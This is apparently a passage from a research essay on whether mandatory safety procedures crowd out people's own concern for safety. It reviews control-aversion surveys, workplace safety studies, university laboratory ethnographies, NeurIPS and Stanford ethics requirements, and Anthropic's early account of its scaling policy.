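control aversion = agreement if voluntary − agreement if enforced

A driver who answers 4 and then 1 has a score of 3. A negative score means enforcement made someone more willing, which Schmelz and Bowles count as crowding in.

Depending on the behaviour, roughly 32 to 56 per cent of respondents agreed less under enforcement, 6 to 21 per cent agreed more, and the rest gave the same answer twice. The drop was large for a limit on room temperature, which 63 per cent agreed with (a rating of 3 or 4) when it was voluntary but only 25 per cent when it was enforced. At least 38 per cent of respondents therefore agreed with the voluntary limit but not the enforced one. The average drop was 52 per cent larger for the climate measures than for the Covid measures.

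#### Who objected

People who rated themselves as more altruistic agreed more with the voluntary behaviours and were also more control averse. Schmelz and Bowles see this as consistent with crowding out, because an entirely selfish person has no goodwill for a rule to displace. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale, since someone whose agreement starts at 4 can drop more points than someone who starts at 1.

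People more concerned about climate change, however, agreed more with the policies and were less control averse about some of them, although these effects were modest. A safety researcher's concern is probably more like concern about climate change than like general altruism, because it relates directly to the rule's purpose. If so, the survey is more reassuring about safety rules than its headline figures suggest.

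Believing that a measure works made a larger difference. Among people who strongly believed that masks and travel limits were effective, enforcement raised average agreement. For most of the other measures, this belief only reduced control aversion, and for the measures on meat and room temperature it didn't reduce it at all. Schmelz and Bowles suspect that people react to rules about their bodies and homes before they consider the merits. Required safety tests don't intrude in that way, so a researcher's reaction to being ordered to run a test may depend a lot on whether she thinks it detects anything.

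These are correlations, and causation may run in either direction. Schmelz and Bowles give the example of a keen driver who worries about the climate but hates the idea of a car ban. He may persuade himself that bans don't work, so that his dislike of the rule causes his doubt about it. The direction is also unclear for the feeling that enforcement "restricts my freedom", which was the strongest predictor of control aversion for all five climate measures. The share of respondents who felt this way ranged from 25 per cent for flights to 48 per cent for meat.

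Schmelz and Bowles also tried to reduce the aversion by changing how they introduced the questions. One introduction appealed to conditional cooperation, on the theory that people would feel better about contributing if they knew free-riders faced punishment. Another presented a smaller carbon footprint as a shared moral duty. Neither had a noticeable effect. This is some evidence against the hope that a rule strengthens concern by assuring people that others will do their part, but a few words in a questionnaire are much weaker assurance than seeing colleagues do the work.

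#### How much the answers reveal

The survey measured stated attitudes, and the control games in Jena showed that people report more aversion to control than they act on. In earlier rounds of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures predicted how many people later used the tracing app and got vaccinated. This supports the answers about voluntary measures, but it does not show that enforcement would reduce compliance as much as it reduced stated agreement.

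Control aversion appears in the behaviour of working adults as well as students. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, had 721 working Germans play an online version of the control game. West Germans were more control averse than East Germans, but the difference was significant only among people born before 1980, who had grown up under different regimes. Living under control for decades may therefore make people object to it less. Two years is apparently too short to have this effect, since control aversion towards Covid rules stayed much the same across four rounds of the survey. Most AI staff have worked under a safety framework for a few years at most.

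Trust in whoever makes the rule may matter too. Schmelz told a reporter that trust in leaders can soften the reaction to mandates, in an article republished by Mother Jones (2026). She said she would expect more opposition in the United States than in Germany because Germans trust their government more. In her survey, however, trust in public institutions had only modest effects. Staff at an AI developer may trust their employer more than they would a government, because they chose it, or less, if they have had a dispute with it over a release.

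Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should avoid mandates. They model a city that bans conventional cars from its centre, in which a person buys an electric car if

c_e(e) − v < c_c

Here c_e is the cost of an electric car, e is the share of cars already electric, v is the extra amount the buyer would pay to help the climate, and c_c is the cost of a conventional car. The ban raises c_c by making conventional cars less useful, but it also lowers v because people resent it. If v falls only moderately, more people buy electric cars. Charging stations and mass production then reduce c_e, and past a tipping point people may keep switching even after the ban ends. If v falls too far, the city can never lift the ban without losing the gains.

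Required safety tests could have a similar effect if they leave behind software and skills that make other tests easier to run. Staff might then do more work that isn't required, even if they are slightly less enthusiastic about it. In the model, lifting the ban is safest if the resentment disappears with it. At the Haifa day-care centres, however, parents kept arriving late after the fine ended.

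### Following the rules and going beyond them

Researchers have for decades surveyed workers in construction, oil and gas, aviation and similar industries, where safety rules are enforced. *Perceptions of Safety at Work* (Griffin and Neal, 2000) divides these workers' behaviour into safety compliance and safety participation. Safety compliance means following the rules, such as wearing protective equipment and keeping to procedures. Safety participation means voluntary effort beyond the rules, such as helping a colleague work safely or attending an optional safety meeting.

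Participation is the closest measure in this research to voluntary safety work at an AI developer, though the questionnaires cover helpfulness and initiative more than searching for dangers that nobody has described. They still allow a rough test. If supervision crowds out concern, workers with strict managers should comply more and participate less.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces*, combined 102 studies with 107,109 participants in 24 countries. Transactional managers set clear expectations and reward or correct people according to results. Transformational managers appeal to a shared purpose and set an example. The table gives the correlations for these styles and four others:

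| Leadership style | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with participation | Samples for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational | 0.20 | 0.28 | 38 and 36 |
| Empowering | 0.23 | 0.28 | 7 and 8 |
| Transactional | 0.17 | 0.21 | 8 and 6 |
| Autocratic | 0.26 | −0.19 | 2 and 2 |
| Abusive | 0.35 | −0.27 | 2 and 2 |
| Hands-off | −0.48 | 0.27 | 1 and 2 |

These correlations are fairly weak. Even 0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in workers' participation. But transactional leadership is the ordinary way to enforce a rule, and workers under it report more participation.

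Workers under autocratic and abusive managers are obedient but volunteer less, as crowding out predicts. The evidence for this is very thin, because each correlation comes from two samples with 794 people in total. The participation figure for hands-off managers also comes from 794 people, so all of these correlations may come from the same workers. Li and colleagues also report a larger split for "destructive" managers, with correlations of 0.54 for compliance and −0.39 for participation. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their overall figure of −0.33 for the same managers, and one of the signs may be wrong.

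All 102 studies relied on workers' own reports. A worker who likes his job may describe both his manager and himself generously, which would create a positive correlation between the two and could hide some crowding out. Managers could bias the results the other way by supervising careless workers most closely, as the Liberian trucking managers did with drivers they distrusted.

#### Direction and inspiration

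In other meta-analyses too, ordinary enforcement was not associated with less voluntary effort. Clarke (2013), in *Safety leadership*, found that active transactional leadership was positively associated with both compliance and participation, while transformational leadership was mainly associated with participation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee*, pooled 35 samples and found that both styles were positively related to participation, transformational leadership more strongly, while passive leadership had no positive relationship with it.

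A meta-analysis by Zhanna Lyubykh and three colleagues at the University of Calgary covers 175 articles and 104,364 employees. According to Haskayne School of Business' *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022), task-oriented leadership had the largest effect on safety motivation, as well as on compliance and participation. This is the hardest result for a simple crowding-out account to explain, because that account predicts that close direction reduces motivation. Lyubykh and her colleagues suggest that clear instructions help because employees can find inspiring messages about change ambiguous.

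Li and colleagues instead found that transformational leadership contributed most to safety performance. The results may differ because researchers sort managers into different categories, and because those categories overlap. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between transformational and transactional leadership. Managers who inspire people often also check their work, so surveys can't easily separate the effects of the two styles.

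It is unclear how well this applies to offices. Li and colleagues found the strongest link between leadership and safety in low-risk workplaces such as finance and information technology, at 0.30 compared with 0.18 in high-risk ones, but Zhao and colleagues found a greater influence on participation in high-risk industries. Office surveys also cover matters such as emergency drills and badly arranged desks, while an AI researcher's work may endanger strangers much more than it endangers her.

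#### Climate, pressure and motives over time

In *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, Neal and Griffin define safety climate as what workers think of the safety policies, procedures and practices where they work. In Clarke's analysis, safety climate accounted for the whole link between transactional leadership and participation. A manager who checks safety work may therefore encourage workers to volunteer mainly by convincing them that the organisation takes safety seriously.

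Surveys that follow workers over time are more informative than a single questionnaire. *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes for Ethnic Minority Construction Workers* reports Neal and Griffin's finding that a better safety climate predicted higher safety motivation later, and that motivation in turn predicted later participation but not compliance. If that holds elsewhere, an employer who only counts completed procedures will not notice when motivation falls, because motivation mostly affects voluntary work. However, *How safety leadership influences employee safety participation and compliance through safety knowledge*, published in December 2025, cites other longitudinal evidence that climate predicts compliance more reliably than participation.

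Pressure at work can wear people down whatever they think of the rules. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, analysed 203 samples and found that demands such as hazards and complexity were associated with burnout, while knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment were associated with engagement. A supportive environment explained more of the differences in safety than any other resource in every industry they studied, but the most damaging kind of demand varied by industry. An exhausted researcher who stops following her hunches may need a lighter workload more than a different kind of rule.

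Some researchers have applied self-determination theory directly to safety. The theory distinguishes autonomous motivation from controlled motivation, which comes from pressure or rewards. Their findings on controlled motivation conflict. *Impact of farmer professional cooperative on safety production behavior* cites a study in which autonomous motivation predicted safer behaviour and controlled motivation predicted less safe behaviour. *How Do Psychological Cognition and Institutional Environment Affect the Unsafe Behavior*, a paper on construction workers, cites work in which controlled motivation had no relationship with people's pursuit of their goals.

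Neither result would show that pressure displaces belief. People who work safely only under pressure may never have believed in safety, or their employers may give them few other reasons to work safely. *Influence of Social Safety Capital on Safety Citizenship Behavior* studied voluntary safety effort but measured only autonomous motivation, on the ground that such behaviour is spontaneous, so it cannot test whether controlled motivation reduces that effort. A better study would measure both kinds of motivation in the same workers before and after a new rule.

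Research on pilots suggests why an employer can't rely on external pressure alone. Accidents are rare, so a pilot who takes a risk usually lands safely and sees no harm from it. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Operations* concludes that fear of a bad outcome will often be too weak to change such behaviour. The disasters that AI frameworks address are rarer still, so a researcher could skimp on tests for years without seeing any consequence. An employer can detect missing tests, but whether the researcher thinks carefully about a result depends more on her own reasons for doing so.

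### Compliance with and without attention

Workers can follow the same procedure with very different amounts of care. *More to safety compliance than meets the eye* (Hu, Yeo and Griffin, 2020) distinguishes deep compliance, in which people try to achieve the purpose of a rule, from surface compliance, in which they do just enough to appear compliant. For example, a welder who signs a permit without checking the valves complies only on the surface. Surface compliance is close to letter compliance at an AI developer.

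Hu and colleagues twice surveyed workers whose jobs involved safety procedures. Workers who thought that managers were committed to safety reported more deep compliance and less surface compliance, or going through the motions. Deep compliance was associated with fewer accidents, injuries and near misses, and surface compliance with more. This doesn't prove that surface compliance causes accidents, because workers in badly run or dangerous places may have both more accidents and more pointless forms.

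The finding most relevant to crowding out is that workers who expected punishment for breaking rules reported more deep compliance. Hu and colleagues had thought that expecting punishment would also predict surface compliance, but it did not. These results run against the usual account of control, in which threats make workers look obedient and stop thinking. Perhaps these workers took the threat as evidence that the rules mattered, or perhaps people who already take rules seriously are more aware of the penalties.

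The results of a later survey, *Exploring the relationships among safety leadership, safety climate, psychological contract of safety*, partly conflict with this. Better safety leadership and climate predicted more of both kinds of compliance. If so, managers who push for safety get more careful checking and more box-ticking, and a developer would have to look at the quality of its tests to know which it was getting. For example, a reviewer could ask a researcher why she chose her prompts or what result would have changed her mind.

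### The case that paperwork erodes care

Critics of safety paperwork believe that an organisation can have committed managers and sensible rules and still exhaust its staff's attention. In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), Dekker describes how safety increasingly means formal rules, specialised roles and managers who must account for their subordinates' safety record. He attributes the change to regulation, liability, insurance, contracting and better technology for surveillance and data storage. He grants that the change has reduced harm and made safety more transparent and consistent.

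But Dekker argues that bureaucracy also has effects that work against its purpose. He says each new initiative achieves less, people manipulate the numbers, members of the organisation lose freedom and creativity, and the organisation cannot predict unexpected events. The last effect would matter most for AI developers, because their frameworks already cover the search for unknown dangers less than any other part of safety work.

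Drew Rae and colleagues gave a narrower form of the argument in 2018, when they introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist for safety's sake but don't make operations safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways Rae's team thought clutter builds up. Organisations duplicate activities that serve the same purpose, extend rules beyond the work they suit (by making office staff follow field protocols, for instance), and specify simple precautions in too much detail. They can easily add a task after an accident but rarely get an opportunity to remove one.

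Light regulation can make this worse. Under functional regulation, a government tells companies to design their own safety systems and then checks that the systems exist. In *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020), Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues examine how internal bureaucracy grows when governments step back in this way. Companies can turn simple requirements into very complicated systems because they also want to satisfy clients, auditors and their own specialists. California's SB 53 similarly requires a developer to write and follow its own framework. A researcher at such a company may blame the law for a form that her compliance department created.

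#### What construction workers described

Raheemy and colleagues tested the idea of clutter in North American construction. They held three day-long discussions with 29 safety professionals, and one researcher then spent about 200 hours with 26 people on 11 building sites. Workers in a pilot study had struggled to discuss clutter in the abstract, so the researcher followed crews through full shifts and asked what each activity was for and how long it took.

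The resulting classification has 11 types of clutter. Most are defects in how people carry out an otherwise useful activity, such as making it too long, involving the wrong people or burying the important information. A smaller group covers activities that have little value however well people do them, because they rest on a false assumption or outdated conditions. On this view, asking whether a safety test is clutter is usually too crude, because the test may be worth running even if part of the process around it, such as a fourth approval form, is not worthwhile.

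AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary from Australia's professional body for workplace safety, quotes several of the workers. One spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before work could start. A supervisor saw a crew get the same hazard information at three meetings in one day. An electrician said of the paperwork, "I do not believe any of these help us be safe."

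Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, heard similar complaints from 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. A union representative described 32-page safety plans and said he could remember only the first few pages. An employers' representative said companies knew that nobody read the longest plans, so they added a short risk-assessment card. A contractor dealt with four or five external auditors in a year, each with different ideas about what his system should contain. Because both unions and employers complained, the complaints are harder to dismiss as one side's dislike of regulation, although construction companies helped fund the research.

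#### Lost time or lost concern

Most of these accounts describe time displacement. A field leader complained to Raheemy's team that time wasted on forms kept him from being on site, where he thought he could protect people. He evidently still cared about safety and resented the forms for getting in the way. The electrician doubted the forms but still believed electricity was dangerous. Removing the useless paperwork might be enough to get both of them doing useful safety work again.

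Raheemy and colleagues also argue that clutter makes workers cynical and encourages them to equate safety with completed paperwork. This claim is closer to crowding out, but it rests mainly on earlier arguments and interviews. None of these studies measured the same workers' concern before and after the paperwork grew. The interviewers also set out to study clutter, so they were likely to hear more about bad forms than about forms that had prevented an accident.

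The evidence that safety paperwork burdens workers is stronger than the evidence that it causes accidents. Observation and interviews show that it can take a lot of time and that experienced workers consider much of it useless. The survey by Hu and colleagues links superficial compliance with accidents but does not show that paperwork produced the superficial compliance. Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed before anyone can claim that clutter causes serious injuries. They point out that deaths and serious injuries in North American construction have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management, but this could have many causes. The randomised inspections in California, meanwhile, reduced injuries.

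Lim and colleagues note that the effects of removing supposed clutter also remain untested, and warn that an organisation could remove something protective by mistake. An employer could test this by dropping duplicate forms at randomly chosen sites and comparing voluntary safety effort and injuries there with those at other sites. AI developers have too few teams for such a comparison, but they could start by removing duplicate forms and approvals that nobody reads. Removing a test that has never found anything is riskier, because a later model may fail it.

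## Scientists and AI researchers under mandatory safety and ethics procedures

Scientists who have to follow compulsory procedures are a closer comparison for safety researchers at AI developers than construction workers, who mostly follow procedures that other people designed. Scientists usually choose their own methods, and few people outside their field can tell whether they chose well. Safety researchers are in much the same position. The studies described here recorded what people did, wrote, or said about the requirement, but none measured anyone's concern both before and after a procedure took effect.

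### Who did the safety work at Eastern University

In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency spent five days inspecting a research university with more than 500 laboratories. It recorded over 3,000 violations. Both sides regarded all but one as minor, and the university had no record of toxic emissions or radioactive leaks. The agency objected mainly that practices varied widely between laboratories and that nobody could say who was responsible for what. To settle the case, the university agreed to design a management system for laboratory hazards within five years.

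In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied a university they call Eastern University. With a team of ethnographers, they watched its safety system develop from 2001 to 2007, sitting in on committees, interviewing staff and spending time in laboratories. The study describes how people behaved and what they said about it, but does not measure how much they cared about safety.

Before the inspection, specialists in radiation, biological hazards and chemical waste had looked after safety and advised each laboratory case by case. The new system made the scientists and their departments formally responsible for safety. It also created coordinators, who each inspected a department's laboratories and persuaded researchers to fix problems.

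In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey (2013) describe the committee that had to define the scientists' responsibility. The university's lawyer insisted that professors accept responsibility, but told the committee that professors could have helpers, since being responsible didn't require doing everything themselves. Each professor signed a list of duties. A student or technician checked the laboratory every week, and the coordinator and central safety staff inspected it twice a year. Auditors who came to certify the system found full compliance, even though many professors knew little about the system. Huising and Silbey conclude that the support staff around the professors made practices safer but also shielded the professors from consequences.

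Formal responsibility therefore moved towards the scientists, while compliance staff did most of the daily work. This is weak evidence of crowding out. Specialists had also done much of the work under the old arrangement, so many professors may never have had much concern to lose.

Finding a hazard may not prevent an accident if the people who find it cannot correct it themselves. In October 2008, inspectors at the University of California, Los Angeles, visited a chemistry laboratory and sent its professor 31 findings, including that people were not wearing lab coats. About two months later, a chemical that ignites in air fatally burned a technician in the laboratory who was not wearing a lab coat. An AI developer could fail in the same way if its required tests revealed a danger and nobody with authority over the model acted on the result.

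A scientist who cares about safety may still leave an inspection finding uncorrected. Eastern's professors couldn't repair a broken fume hood or eyewash themselves and had to wait for the university's notoriously slow facilities office. Many of the problems that inspectors kept reporting were of this kind.

#### What can go down the drain

The coordinators did some of the most useful safety work at Eastern without any rule requiring it. A researcher asked one of them what scientists could pour down a laboratory sink, and specialists gave conflicting answers. The coordinators spent weeks on the question, asking scientists, colleagues at other institutions, one coordinator's spouse and eventually the people who ran the university's plumbing.

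They discovered that many scientists believed tanks in the basement purified whatever was poured down the sink. One old building did have a treatment system, and scientists who moved out of it had kept their habits and taught them to students. Some buildings from the 1960s also had tanks, but forty years of renovations had disconnected or removed many of them. The coordinators had stickers put above sinks across the university, listing 11 categories of substance that were safe to pour away.

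This resembles a safety researcher's hunch about a danger no test covers, and it happened inside a compliance system. Huising and Silbey think three conditions made it possible: a credible threat of outside inspection, plenty of unscheduled time, and managers who left the coordinators alone. The coordinators' only fixed commitments were a monthly meeting, a yearly meeting and two rounds of inspections a year. The threat of inspection evidently did not stop them from searching, and may have given them a reason to. If they had spent their weeks filling in forms, they would probably never have learned about the tanks, however much they cared.

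But Huising and Silbey studied only one university, so they can't show that these conditions caused the searching. Some coordinators with the same freedom took little part, and a few had left within months.

#### Experts who lost their discretion

The specialists reacted worst to the new system. They had governed themselves for fifty years and were now supposed to turn their judgement into documents that less qualified people could use. One said the way to deal with such initiatives was to "ignore it until it goes away". They kept what they knew about the drains to themselves and argued against the sticker.

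Their behaviour looks like reactance, and it came from the people who knew most about the hazards. It also has other explanations. They stood to lose status to the coordinators, and they had learned from earlier management fads that waiting usually worked. They also had a reasonable technical objection, because one list for every building was stricter than some laboratories needed and created more waste to collect. At an AI developer, an experienced tester who objects to a standard test may be defending her independence, or she may know that the test is wrong for the model.

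A quarrel on the committee gives a clearer sign that people can put in less effort when they lose a say in the rules. Its members had spent months agreeing how to respond to minor, moderate and serious incidents. The lawyer then edited their text. Many of her changes were only grammatical, but the members were so offended that they stopped taking part in the planning for a long time. A dean warned that morale was low and that people were becoming less willing to do their best. The members asked for complete minutes and recorded votes before they would continue. There is no sign that they also became careless in the laboratory.

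### Chemists and biologists under the same rule

Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, found that Eastern's biology and chemistry departments reacted differently to the new system. The departments occupied adjoining buildings, used many of the same hazardous materials and together produced about 70 per cent of the campus's hazardous waste. Her team had expected scientists to resist the system, and had expected differences to depend on the level of risk or on how each laboratory was run, rather than on the department.

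Most of the biologists considered the rules an interruption and said their students had no time for them. One asked why the department couldn't refuse, which made her colleagues laugh. The resistance faded once the university offered to pay for new staff. They wanted a coordinator who answered to the central administration, and were happy to let the central office train their students and keep the records.

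The chemists said they already did all this, and did it better. "We can't be scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another," one of them told a biologist. They did not want anyone from the central office policing their laboratories. They trained their own students and designed their own inspection form. Twice a year, a professor and a graduate student inspected every research group without warning.

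Both departments ended up complying with the law, but one treated safety as part of its science while the other mostly left it to staff. A regulator who looked only at compliance would have missed this difference.

The chemists' system seems to support self-determination theory. It dated from 1990, when the federal workplace safety agency began to require laboratories to write their own safety plans. The plans had to protect people effectively, but the agency did not dictate their contents. According to the professor in charge of chemical safety, researchers had previously derided orders from the safety office, such as a ban on shorts. He thought people would cooperate if they helped write the rules. He also thought it important to check that they followed them, so the chemists held surprise inspections too.

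But every department at Eastern had received the same freedom in 1990, and most had done little with it. Their plans sat in thick binders and hardly changed from year to year. Letting experts write their own rules evidently isn't enough to make them care.

Silbey attributes the difference to the history and organisation of the two sciences. Chemists had protected themselves against fumes and fire for centuries and had long worked closely with industry. Chemistry laboratories also had few permanent employees, while biology laboratories had managers and technicians who could take on the work for a professor. On this account, the chemists' concern came first, and it led them both to write good rules and to resent outsiders. They also had an ordinary interest in keeping the administration out of their department. The study covers only two departments and has no measure of how the scientists felt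 before 1990, so it can't separate these causes.

Many safety researchers at AI developers resemble the chemists, because their research consists of looking for dangers in models. They may accept demanding checks from colleagues and resent much lighter ones from a legal department. Researchers who build new capabilities may be more like the biologists, and gladly leave safety to the safety team. A developer that hires more safety staff could get better testing while its other employees think about danger no more than before, or even less.

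How compliance staff behave also affects whether scientists cooperate. Huising, in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two professional groups that oversaw compliance among the same university scientists. Both had formal authority, but this did not guarantee that scientists would listen. One group did menial work with contaminated materials as well as its expert tasks, and Huising attributes its success in winning voluntary compliance to that work. This finding, too, concerns behaviour rather than motives. A scientist may cooperate with staff who take away her waste because she trusts their judgement or because she wants them to keep collecting it.

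### Ethics boards and what approval covers

Critics of ethics boards, which must approve most university research on human beings, worry that scientists will treat a board's approval as a substitute for thinking about ethics. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty, drawing mainly on his experience of serving on a Canadian board, argued in *Ethics Creep* (2004) that following the rules was becoming detached from acting ethically. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards and learned a good deal about how boards operate and how much their decisions vary, but little about whether boards protect participants. The worry is plausible, but neither work measured whether researchers think less about ethics once a board has approved their plans.

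Boards also leave out much of what matters in AI. Under American federal rules, they are supposed to weigh the risks to participants but not the long-range effects of applying the findings. A project that trains a model on public text may have no participants. In 2020 a leading AI conference and a Stanford funding programme each tried to make researchers consider the wider effects of their work.

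### What NeurIPS authors wrote

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The organisers demanded little. Authors whose work was theoretical could write that the statement did not apply, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because its statement was poor. The statement did not count towards the page limit, so writing a longer one required only more time.

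Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and measured only their text. The average statement had 169 words and the median had 138, about one short paragraph. About 10 per cent of authors effectively declined to write one. That share was about a quarter in theory and optimisation, and 1 or 2 per cent in applications and in research on AI's social effects.

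The shortest statements said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and the paper credited particular people with that analysis. Since the rule accepted two-word statements, the GPT-3 team presumably had its own reasons for writing so much. Three-quarters of the theory papers also included a statement, although the organisers had said that very theoretical work did not need one. Some of those researchers may have cared about the question, while others may have written a few sentences to be safe, since the organisers had asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate.

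Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. The researchers call the method crude because an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in medicine, without using any of the words on their list.

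*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. Some researchers gave detailed cases, such as how their method might affect parole decisions. Others named a broad field without saying how their work would affect it, or said that everything depended on how people used the work. Some listed only good consequences. Researchers also warned that their methods might fail if certain assumptions were wrong, a technical limitation that careful researchers might mention anyway.

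The harms they discussed were mostly familiar. In figures that Ashurst and colleagues quote from this study, bias appeared in 24 per cent of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, and effects on jobs in only 6 per cent. A general request to think about consequences therefore seems to have produced mainly concerns the field already had. A developer that wants researchers to look for unknown dangers will probably not achieve much by adding a box for them to a form.

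#### How authors felt about it

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault asked 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year, about their attitudes to the required broader impact statement and what they had done to write it. Respondents disagreed about how important the requirement was. Many were nonchalant about it or called it a burden, even though most had spent less than two hours on their statement and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen per cent had sought outside help. Some supporters of the requirement said thinking the question through was the most valuable part.

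An hour or two is a small burden on a project that takes months, so the complaint may have been about being told to do something that seemed pointless. That would fit the finding from the control games that even weak requirements annoy people. The complaint may also have come from confusion, because authors did not know how reviewers would judge the statements and wanted examples to follow. The organisers said in one place that a poor statement alone could not get a paper rejected, and in another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. With only 50 respondents, the survey can't show how common either reaction was.

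Ashurst and colleagues blame the weak statements mainly on weak incentives and poor guidance. Authors gained nothing from writing a thoughtful statement, and describing possible harms honestly could make their work look bad. Some confused the statements with the impact sections of grant applications, which reward optimism. Others worked rigidly through the four bullet points in the conference's template, a mild form of following the letter of the rule.

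The ethics review that ran alongside the statements had more force. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, a group of ethics advisers assessed it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers, of which the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the statement or removed problematic data. These outcomes are behavioural evidence that review changed some papers. They are weak evidence of its effect on everyone else, because hardly any authors heard from an adviser.

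### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist that mostly covers good scientific practice, such as making results reproducible. In one item, authors state whether they discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work.

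The new wording covers only harms, so authors can't satisfy it with a paragraph about benefits. They can also put the discussion wherever it fits in the paper. But ticking a box is easier than writing a paragraph, and the discussion now counts towards the page limit. The organisers allowed one extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill it with more results instead. Ashurst and colleagues expected the change to make authors' responses harder to monitor, because the relevant sentences could be anywhere in the paper.

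The change closely resembles Deci's puzzle experiment, with periods before, during and after the intervention. A researcher could study people who published at NeurIPS in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and who discussed societal harms in 2019, when nothing required it. If they discussed harms less in 2021 than in 2019, the year of compulsory statements might have weakened their motive, but if they discussed them more, they might have acquired a habit or a conviction.

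The test would be imperfect, because the checklist still put some pressure on authors and public interest in AI's harms was changing at the same time. The two studies of the 2020 statements covered only one year, so they do not allow even this imperfect comparison. They show that many authors did little when the conference demanded little, but not that those authors would have done more without the requirement.

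### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review required researchers applying for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI to also write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and could ask researchers to think further or change their plans. The institute released the money only when the review was complete.

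The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised possible harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, uses the researchers did not intend, and who was represented in the data. In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all said they were willing to go through it again. They also asked for more help in reasoning about these issues.

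The survey measured attitudes and self-reported behaviour. The researchers had a motive to be polite about the review, because the same institute might fund them again. An influence on a project's design could mean anything from a new research partner to an extra sentence in the plan. There was also no comparison group of projects that went without review. Even so, the researchers' responses contrast strikingly with the complaints at NeurIPS, especially since Stanford demanded more.

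| | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Stanford review, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When authors submitted a finished paper | Before funding, when researchers could still change the plan |
| Feedback | Ethics advisers assessed 13 papers | A panel responded to the statements and could ask for revisions |
| Stakes | A poor statement alone could not sink a paper | No money until the review was complete |
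| People | Authors from many countries and every part of the field | Applicants to one institute at one university |

Any of these differences could explain why the Stanford researchers were more positive. Timing is a plausible explanation because a Stanford applicant who thought of a serious harm could still choose different data, while a NeurIPS author who thought of one on the day of the deadline could describe it but could hardly redesign the study. Feedback may have mattered too, since cognitive evaluation theory predicts that people respond better to a check that gives them useful information.

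The high stakes at Stanford did not provoke an obvious backlash, which is slight evidence against the idea that experts resent a requirement more when it is backed by consequences. But people who apply to an institute for human-centred AI probably care more than average about AI's effects on people, so self-selection alone could explain much of the goodwill.

A funder could separate these causes by sending every applicant the same questions and randomly choosing which applicants receive comments from a panel. To test for crowding out, it would also have to follow the researchers to their next project, without panel review, and see whether they still ask who might get hurt.

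## Accounts from inside AI developers of what safety frameworks changed

Some staff at AI developers have written about working under a safety framework, and the most detailed accounts come from Anthropic. These accounts bear more directly on the question than any experiment with students or truck drivers. But none of them measures anyone's concern, and nearly every writer has a stake in how readers judge the framework.

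### The first eight months

Anthropic published *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2024, eight months after adopting the policy and shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic wanted other companies to adopt frameworks too, so it had a reason to describe its own as workable and popular.

The company called the policy "a powerful rallying point" and said many teams' recent objectives were directly connected to it. Staff had used it to discuss timelines, headcount and trade-offs, and about 8 per cent of employees now worked on security or closely related work. A company can reorganise around a shared goal in this way even if nobody there cares more about the danger than before.

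Anthropic also encouraged employees to feel ownership of the policy and suggest improvements. It sent all employees evaluation reports and quarterly updates on future safeguards, and said their suggestions had helped a great deal. These steps are much like those that self-determination theorists recommend. But the company did not report how many employees made suggestions, what changes they led to, or how the other employees felt.

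The new security rules were a harder test of employees' goodwill, since Anthropic expected them to change every part of the daily routine. Anthropic worried most that someone would steal a model through an employee's compromised device, so staff would get only temporary access to sensitive systems, with as few permissions as possible, and would need other people's approval.

An agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game might have taken such a restriction as an insult. Anthropic said its staff received it well because they already reviewed one another's work in engineering, research, communications and finance. That is plausible, since the rule extended an existing habit and did not single anyone out, but it is still the employer's judgement of how its employees felt.

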